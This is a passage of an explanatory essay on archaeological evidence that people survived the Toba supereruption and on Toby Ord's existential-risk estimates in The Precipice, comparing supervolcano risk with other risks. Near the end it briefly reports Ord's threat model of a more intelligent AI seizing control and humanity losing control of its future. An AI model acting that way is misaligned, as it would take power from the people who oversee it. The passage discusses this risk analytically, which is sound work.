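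The University of Queensland's *Stone tools reveal humans survived volcanic super eruption* (2020) mentions *Homo sapiens* teeth from Sumatra, the island where Toba stands, that date to between 73 and 63 ka. People were therefore living in rainforest there within about 10,000 years of the eruption, though that is ample time for newcomers to have resettled the island.

### The South African coast

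The most detailed record of people staying in one place comes from South Africa's south coast, about 9,000 kilometres from Toba. In *Humans Thrived in South Africa through the Toba Eruption*, Smith, Jacobs and colleagues (2018) report finding microscopic volcanic glass from Toba (cryptotephra) at two sites there, a rock shelter at Pinnacle Point and an open-air site at Vleesbaai. They sampled the sediment at every centimetre of depth, dissolved the carbonates in acid, sieved out the finest and coarsest grains and separated the glass with a heavy liquid. They found fewer than five shards per gram, then compared the chemistry of the shards with that of known eruptions.

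The two sites are 8.7 kilometres apart, and luminescence dating alone could not show whether people used them in the same millennium. Glass from a single eruption settles across a region at almost the same time, so the level where it first appears should be the same age at both sites. Archaeologists can therefore study the shelter and the open-air camp as parts of one landscape. Smith and colleagues think the same group probably used both.

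Excavators at Pinnacle Point had recorded the positions of more than 400,000 finds to the millimetre. The glass first appears, and is most abundant, in windblown sand just above a dense layer of occupation debris. About 10 centimetres of sand without glass lie above that, followed by a series of intact hearths. The finds continue without a break through the level where the glass appears and become denser higher up. Soon after the eruption, people at the shelter began regularly making small stone blades and heating a rock called silcrete to make it easier to work. Both practices lasted for thousands of years.

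The glass evidence is thin. The team counted 49 shards at Pinnacle Point but measured a full set of major elements in only three, and the chemistry of those three differs slightly from Toba's, probably because of weathering. A statistical comparison still gave each analysed shard from Pinnacle Point and Vleesbaai a probability above 96% of coming from Toba. The Vleesbaai shards match Toba almost perfectly, but burrowing animals and soil formation may have moved them, so the team could not tell exactly which level dates to the eruption. The 900 or so artefacts at Vleesbaai come from a single layer about 1.5 metres above the highest shard. The site therefore can't be used to compare life before and after the eruption, and the case for continuity depends on Pinnacle Point.

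A busy site could also have been a refuge. If people from harsher country had crowded onto this food-rich coast, the finds there would have multiplied even as the total population fell. Smith and colleagues raise this possibility and leave open whether the people on this coast were the only survivors. The coast was not one of Ambrose's tropical refuges, but the finds would be compatible with a severe bottleneck elsewhere. The retreating sea was also changing the shelter's surroundings, for reasons unrelated to Toba.

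### Fishing in Ethiopia

An inland site with fewer advantages is a better test of the refuge idea. In 2024 John Kappelman and colleagues reported on Shinfa-Metema 1, beside a tributary of the Blue Nile in the lowlands of northwestern Ethiopia. Ostrich eggshells there date to 75,700 years ago, plus or minus 4,700 years, according to The Spokesman-Review's *A supervolcano erupted 74,000 years ago. Here’s how humans survived it*. Glass from the Toba eruption lies in the middle of the site's occupation layers.

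The team used isotopes in eggshell and fossil mammal teeth to reconstruct the climate. The University of Texas at Austin's *Surviving a Volcanic Supereruption May Have Facilitated Human Dispersal Out of Africa* explains that the dry seasons were as long as in some of the most seasonally arid parts of East Africa today. When the river stopped flowing, people hunted animals that came to the remaining waterholes. As the pools shrank, fish became easy to catch without special equipment. Cut marks on bones show that people also butchered animals ranging from antelope to monkeys. Small triangular stone points from the site may be the oldest known arrowheads.

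After the eruption, the dry season apparently lengthened and people turned more to fish. They processed almost four times as much fish as before, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Stone Age People Survived a Supervolcano Eruption by Adapting to Dry Periods*. The article also gives an estimate that people used the site for only five to ten years. If that is right, Shinfa-Metema 1 covers the years when a volcanic winter would have been at its worst, in far more detail than any other site.

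It is harder to establish whether the eruption contributed to the change in diet. Park and colleagues conclude that the eruption is unlikely to have significantly affected people in Africa, because the drought at Lake Chala, well over 1,000 kilometres to the south, was brief. One or two unusually dry seasons could still have filled a camp with fish bones, but so could an ordinary drought or a change in the river. The evidence that people were still there after the glass fell doesn't depend on what caused the change in diet.

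Curtis Marean, who worked on both the Ethiopian and South African studies, says in Arizona State University's *Toba super-eruption unveils new insights into early human migration* (2024) that the Ethiopian site confirms the result from Pinnacle Point. The site does show that people on South Africa's southern coast were not the only survivors, but it is weaker evidence against Ambrose, who expected most survivors to be in tropical Africa. He also suggested southern India as a refuge, although he thought the ash might have made it less suitable.

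Kappelman's team also proposes that shrinking waterholes drew people along seasonal rivers and eventually out of Africa. Rachel Lupien, a geoscientist at Aarhus University, told The Spokesman-Review that she was not yet convinced. A few dry years at one site are a poor guide to the climate thousands of years later, when the main migration probably happened.

### A gap in Arabia

Bretzke, Kim and colleagues (2026), however, suggest that a local population in Arabia may have died out between about 80 and 60 ka, with Toba as a possible key factor. *Evidence from Buhais Rockshelter for human settlement in Arabia* describes a shelter in the United Arab Emirates about 15 kilometres from Jebel Faya, another long-used site. The Jebel Faya sequence ends at about 80 ka, and people next appear in the area at Buhais, at around 60 ka, with different tools. Levallois methods dominated the earlier industry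 but are scarce among the 1,039 artefacts from the later one.

Their argument depends on the dates. They report no Toba ash at Buhais, and the eruption came about 6,000 years after the last known occupation at Jebel Faya. The gap in occupation also lasted about 20,000 years, far longer than any cooling that climate researchers can attribute to the eruption.

Drought is a simpler explanation. Stalagmites in Hoti Cave in Oman stopped growing at about 78 ka, which suggests that little water was reaching the cave. Climate models also indicate poor conditions in Arabia between about 75 and 60 ka. The tools at Buhais change abruptly again by 35 ka, after another very dry phase and without a comparable eruption that could explain the change.

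Archaeologists had often assumed that Arabia was largely uninhabitable between about 60 and 16 ka, until excavations at Buhais revealed three periods of occupation within that span. New sites could also fill the earlier gap in finds. For now, Buhais is good evidence that people in this part of Arabia disappeared or became very scarce, but it only weakly supports Toba as the cause.

### How a tradition can outlast a collapse

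A later eruption in Japan shows that continuity in artefacts can be misleading. The Kikai-Akahoya eruption, about 7,300 years ago, came from a caldera off the southern island of Kyushu and scores 7 on the Volcanic Explosivity Index, one step below Toba. People in the Japanese islands hunted, fished and gathered, as people did at the time of Toba, but they also made pottery. In *Divergent demographic responses to the Kikai-Akahoya volcanic catastrophe in mid-Holocene Japan*, Crema, Kuwahata and colleagues (2026) estimated how the islands' population changed.

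The method assumes that a larger population leaves more material for archaeologists to date. The team divided Japan's four main islands into 61 hexagons and compared the frequency of radiocarbon dates in the 750 years before and after the eruption. They allowed for archaeologists having dug far more in some places than in others.

There is about a 98% probability that the population of southern and central Kyushu fell after the eruption, although it may already have been shrinking. In northern Kyushu the population probably kept growing, perhaps because survivors moved there from the south and the coast still provided food. The population also fell around Ise Bay, hundreds of kilometres to the northeast. Ash thickness did not reliably predict how each region's population changed.

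One style of pottery, Nishinosono, nevertheless continues through the ash layer even in southern Kyushu. Some potters or their pupils must have survived, but an archaeologist with only the pottery could easily have missed the collapse around them. The stone tools in India can likewise show that a way of making things survived, but not how many people did, because a few hundred people can keep a tradition going as well as many thousands can.

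The Japanese figures can understate a population where thick ash has buried sites, and some regions have too few dates for a firm answer. Because the growth rates are averages over 750 years, they would not show a decline if a disruption lasted less than a century and the population recovered quickly.

Researchers cannot repeat this analysis for Toba, because radiocarbon dating works only to about 50,000 years ago. With dating errors of thousands of years, they could miss even an enormous loss of life. A population that lost nine-tenths of its members and then grew by 0.5% a year would recover in about 460 years, less than a sixth of the dating error at Dhaba. Pinnacle Point and Shinfa-Metema 1 provide tighter limits because people left hearths, tools or food remains there soon after the first volcanic glass fell. These remains make a long absence unlikely at those two sites, but they cannot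 show how many people died elsewhere.

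## How The Precipice estimates natural risk and compares it with AI

Ord's estimate of natural risk does not depend on how many people Toba killed. *The Precipice* gives a range of 0.8 to 18°C for the cooling after the eruption, favours the low end, about 1 to 2°C, and does not treat Toba as a near-extinction. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), a podcast interview that came out with the book, Ord said of the theory that Toba nearly wiped humanity out that the dates don't quite line up and that people have grown more sceptical.

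Ord worries about famine after a future eruption. The world stores about six months of food, so a volcanic winter that ruined harvests could starve billions of people and might bring down civilisation. He puts the chance of a supereruption in the next hundred years at about 1 in 200, and the chance of an existential catastrophe from one at 1 in 10,000. In all his estimates, an existential catastrophe means the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, through extinction or through a collapse or other state from which it cannot recover.

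| Source of risk | Chance of existential catastrophe within 100 years |
|---|---|
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| **All natural risks** | **about 1 in 10,000** |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
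| Other anthropogenic risks | 1 in 50 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen anthropogenic risks | 1 in 30 |
| Unaligned AI (roughly, AI whose aims conflict with human values) | 1 in 10 |
| **All risks** | **1 in 6** |

Supervolcanoes account for nearly all of the natural total. Ord leaves "natural" pandemics out of that total because modern travel has changed how diseases spread. He offers the figures as orders of magnitude and says each could easily be three times too high or too low. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, Michael Aird says even this claims too much precision (Aird, 2020).

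Ord has since explained roughly how he arrived at the supervolcano figure of 1 in 10,000. He assumed that a collapse of civilisation was about ten times as likely as direct extinction, and that humanity would recover from nine collapses in ten. Direct extinction and permanent collapse therefore contribute 1 in 20,000 each, and the chance of any collapse, permanent or not, is 1 in 2,000. The split matters because Ord's main argument about natural risk applies only to extinction.

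### The argument from survival

Scientists discovered many natural threats only in the past century and may discover more, so adding up the known risks could give too low a total. Ord instead estimates the total natural risk from how long humanity has already survived. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries. If the natural risk of extinction is r per century, the chance of surviving that long is (1 − r)^2000.

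| Risk per century | Chance of surviving 2,000 centuries |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2 in a billion |
| 0.34% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 37% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 82% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 98% |

The survival record therefore rules out a risk of 1% per century. A risk of 1 in 10,000 fits the record well, but a risk ten times lower fits slightly better, so survival sets an upper limit on the risk but cannot confirm Ord's figure.

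Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) calculated that ceiling in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*. With a constant yearly extinction rate μ, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). They discarded rates that made survival very unlikely relative to a rate close to zero. For 200,000 years of survival, a cut-off of 1 in 10 means the yearly risk must be below ln(10)/200,000, or 1 in 87,000, and a cut-off of one in a million means it must be below 1 in 14,000. Longer track records give lower ceilings, shown here per century.

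| Track record | Ceiling at a cut-off of 1 in 10 | Ceiling at one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years (early *Homo sapiens* in Ethiopia) | 1 in 870 | 1 in 145 |
| 315,000 years (fossils from Morocco) | 1 in 1,370 | 1 in 230 |
| 2 million years (the genus *Homo*) | 1 in 8,700 | 1 in 1,450 |

The cut-offs are not the probability that the true risk exceeds the ceiling, which also depends on what one believed beforehand.

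Ord's total for natural risk, 1 in 10,000 per century, is less than a tenth of the 1 in 870 that our own species' record supports. It is much closer to the figure for the whole genus and to the extinction rates of similar species. One estimate, corrected for gaps in the fossil record, puts the typical lifespan of a human-like species at 970,000 years, or about 1 extinction in 9,700 centuries. The highest rate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite for mammals is about 1 in 5,600 per century. These comparisons make Ord's figure a reasonable guess for extinction, but they are loose because many of those species died out through slow environmental change or competition, sometimes with our own ancestors.

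### Survivorship bias

Only a species that has survived can examine its own history. If a thousand planets each had a human species and nearly all of those species died out, the survivors would find a long history without extinction and might wrongly conclude that they had been safe.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much this bias could mislead. They assumed that a species must take some step, such as developing language or science, before it can study its past, and that this step happens by chance at a constant rate. If extinction were very likely, the only species to take the step would be those that took it early. For example, if the yearly risk of extinction were 1 in 1,000 and the step normally took a million years, the species that survived to take it would typically do so after only about 1,000 years. Humans have a history of 200,000 years, so the bias is limited. Even if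 the step is extremely slow, the two upper limits on the risk per century rise only from 1 in 870 to about 1 in 500 and from 1 in 145 to about 1 in 120.

This reply fails if the step needs a fixed amount of time. If no species could do science until it was 150,000 years old, only the last 50,000 years of the human record would count as evidence, and the 1 in 870 would loosen to about 1 in 220. If the step needed the full 200,000 years, the record would provide no evidence. Arden Koehler raised a version of this objection in the interview with Ord, saying that a much younger humanity might not have been smart enough to ask the question.

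Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find a fixed timetable implausible because chance plays some part in nearly all biological and cultural change. They note that people in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools by 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. This is decent evidence that the timing of modern behaviour could vary, but weaker evidence that science, which came after farming and writing, could have arrived 100,000 years sooner. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he finds this area of reasoning very confusing, and that some theories about it would create problems for parts of the book.

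The extinction rates of other species are a better safeguard, because humans would be here to measure them whether they were high or low. Other great apes provide a similar check for Toba. If the eruption had been likely to wipe out humanity and our ancestors were merely lucky, other great apes should have suffered too. According to genetic work cited by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, most did not go through a bottleneck around that time, with the possible exceptions of eastern chimpanzees and Sumatran orangutans.

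### Working from eruption rates

Ord's supervolcano estimate can also be compared with how often supereruptions happen. The book's errata page has Ord's explanation of a numerical mistake in that part of the book, so it is safer to start from published rates. These are uncertain too. Pablo's entry on supervolcanoes for the Effective Altruism Forum reproduces a list of research priorities in which Ord calls the existing estimates "very rough".

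In 2018 Rougier and colleagues estimated that a supereruption occurs about once every 17,000 years, whereas a 2004 study had suggested once every 1.1 million years. The newer rate implies about a 1 in 170 chance of a supereruption per century, slightly above Ord's 1 in 200. At that rate, about 1 in 60 supereruptions would have to cause an existential catastrophe for the risk to be 1 in 10,000 per century.

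At this rate, *Homo sapiens* has lived through about twelve supereruptions. If each had a probability p of killing the species, the chance of surviving all twelve would be (1 − p)^12, which falls to 5% when p is 22%. Surviving twelve therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only values of p above 22%. Multiplying 22% by the eruption rate gives an upper limit on the risk of about 1 in 770 per century, about 13 times Ord's figure. Surviving Toba alone is weaker evidence, since one survival rules out only values of p above 95%. The mud of Lake Chala and the hearths at Pinnacle Point are more useful than this count because they are evidence of how severely Toba affected people.

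The twelve also differ greatly in size. Rougier's group put the interval between eruptions as large as Toba anywhere from 60,000 to 6 million years, so most supereruptions are probably much smaller. Flood basalts, vast outpourings of lava that researchers have linked to mass extinctions, occur only once every 20 to 30 million years, or in about one century in 200,000 to 300,000. If flood basalts were the only eruptions that could kill off humanity directly, Ord's implied 1 in 20,000 for direct extinction would be at least ten times too high.

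### A civilisation without a track record

Michael Cassidy, a volcanologist, and Lara Mani of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk think that Ord's argument gives false comfort about the present. Cassidy explained his view in a comment on *Supervolcanoes tail risk has been exaggerated* (Grilo, 2024), an online essay that argues for a far lower risk than Ord's. The last supereruption was in New Zealand about 26,000 years ago, before anyone farmed, so none of the twelve occurred in a world that depends on harvests in a few major growing regions and on ships to carry the food elsewhere.

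They also think that a focus on supereruptions misses much of the danger, because smaller eruptions can release a lot of sulphur too. A 2022 University of Cambridge article presents their case. Ice cores suggest that an eruption ten to a hundred times larger than the one in Tonga that January happens once every 625 years, twice as often as researchers had thought, which is roughly a 1 in 6 chance per century. In some recent climate models, global warming also strengthens the cooling after large tropical eruptions. Mani, Erwin and Johnson, in *Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, likewise argue that the risks from such natural events have grown. If so, the survival argument doesn't cover these risks, because it assumes that risks have stayed constant or fallen.

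Ord thinks humanity has, if anything, become harder to wipe out. People lived only in Africa for about 130,000 of the past 200,000 years, so a disaster on that one continent might have killed everyone. They now live on many continents, grow many kinds of crops and have far better technology. Vasco Grilo, who wrote the essay, adds that the death rate from protein-energy malnutrition fell by 78% between 1990 and 2019. He also notes that Tambora killed about 71,000 people directly in 1815, and guesses that the full toll was around 0.02% of the world's population. Cassidy answers that a more complex world has new weak points, and that export bans or wars could turn a bad harvest into a much worse disaster.

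The two sides disagree less about extinction than they seem to. Cassidy calls the risk from volcanoes alone "extremely extremely low". They disagree mainly about collapse, and Aird also notes that the survival argument works less well there. Ord's assumptions imply that about one supereruption in twelve would bring down civilisation. No supereruption has ever struck a farming society, and a few decades of falling hunger without a shock on that scale are poor evidence of how such a society would cope. Cassidy and Mani are right that this part of the estimate is untested, but that alone doesn't show that it is too low.

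### Grilo's much lower estimate

Grilo puts the near-term risk of extinction from supervolcanoes at 3.38 × 10⁻¹⁴ per year, or about 3 in 100 trillion. This is some 15 million times below the direct-extinction half of Ord's estimate. He multiplied three numbers:

- a 1 in 74,002 chance per year of an eruption worse than Toba, because the last one that large was about 74,000 years ago
- a 0.25% chance that such an eruption would cool the world by 5°C or more, which is the most pessimistic case that McGraw's climate model allowed
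- a one in a million chance that cooling of this size would cause extinction

Cassidy objects that the result relies on a single new climate paper, and that a large eruption may release its sulphur in several bursts over years, which would change the size of the droplets. More fundamentally, he thinks it is unscientific to quantify how societies would react, or to study one risk apart from wars and other crises that might coincide with it. Grilo replies that he used the paper's worst case rather than its best estimate, and that each extra crisis required for extinction makes the whole sequence less likely. He adds that people can at least say where they disagree with a rough number, whereas "very low" could mean almost anything.

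Grilo is right that an explicit number is useful, but the last of his three numbers is hard to defend. He based the one in a million on the typical lifespan of a mammal species, about a million years. That is the chance of extinction in an ordinary year, but he applied it to a world that had just cooled by as much as in the last ice age. He estimated that people could still produce enough food if they shared it equally and wasted none at home, but nobody knows whether they would do this.

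A result this small is also sensitive to any chance that it is wrong. Even a one in a thousand chance that Ord's figure for direct extinction is right would add about 1 in 2 billion to the annual risk, some 15,000 times Grilo's total. Grilo's calculation is a reason to think that Ord's figure may be too high, but it can't support a number anywhere near as small as 3 in 100 trillion.

### Comparing natural risk with AI

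Ord's estimate of the risk from AI is 1,000 times his estimate for supervolcanoes. It is also about 14 times the highest upper bound on natural extinction risk from the survival record, 1 in 145 per century. This second comparison is inexact because the bound covers only extinction, while the AI estimate covers any permanent loss of humanity's potential.

The two numbers also come from very different kinds of evidence. Ord reached 1 in 10 for AI by combining a 50% chance that someone will create AI more intelligent than humanity within the century with a 20% chance that humanity would then lose control of its future. He reasons that humans decide what happens on Earth because of their intelligence and their ability to work together, so something more intelligent could take that position from them. Past centuries cannot test either estimate because no such system existed. Ord says that the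 lack of a reassuring record does not make the risk high, and that a high figure needs separate arguments.

Other comparisons with human-made risks depend on assumptions in the same way. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues start with President Kennedy's estimate that the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis was between one in three and one in two. They then assume, only for illustration, that one nuclear war in a thousand would lead to extinction. The risk in 1962 would then be at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their highest upper bound on the yearly risk from natural causes.

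Aird finds it unclear what Ord's AI estimate covers. Ord focuses on a system that seizes control, but also mentions deliberate misuse and a gradual handover of power to machines, and does not say whether the 1 in 10 includes these. If it doesn't, the total risk from AI would be higher.

Even so, the estimates could be far off without changing the ranking. If the AI figure were ten times too high, the risk would be 1 in 100, still 100 times Ord's natural total and above the highest upper limit on natural risk derived from survival records. To lower the AI risk to 1 in 10,000 while keeping the 50% chance of more intelligent AI, a sceptic would have to put the chance of losing control at 1 in 5,000 instead of 1 in 5. No survival record could refute that view, but it requires a good deal of confidence about a technology with no precedent.

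Ord's overall estimate of 1 in 6 assumes that people will respond to these dangers. He told Wiblin and colleagues that it would be about 1 in 3 if humanity kept mostly ignoring them.

Ord returned to the estimates in February 2024, in a talk published as *The Precipice Revisited*. He discussed climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and AI, but not natural risks. He judged that climate risk had fallen, because the worst emissions path now looked unlikely and scientists had narrowed the range of likely warming. He thought nuclear risk had risen with the war in Ukraine and the prospect of a new arms race. He saw no clear direction for AI risk. Language models learn a lot about human values from text, and governments had begun to take the danger seriously, but the largest technology companies were now racing one another. Ord gave no new numbers, saying that none of the four risks had "moved that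 far".
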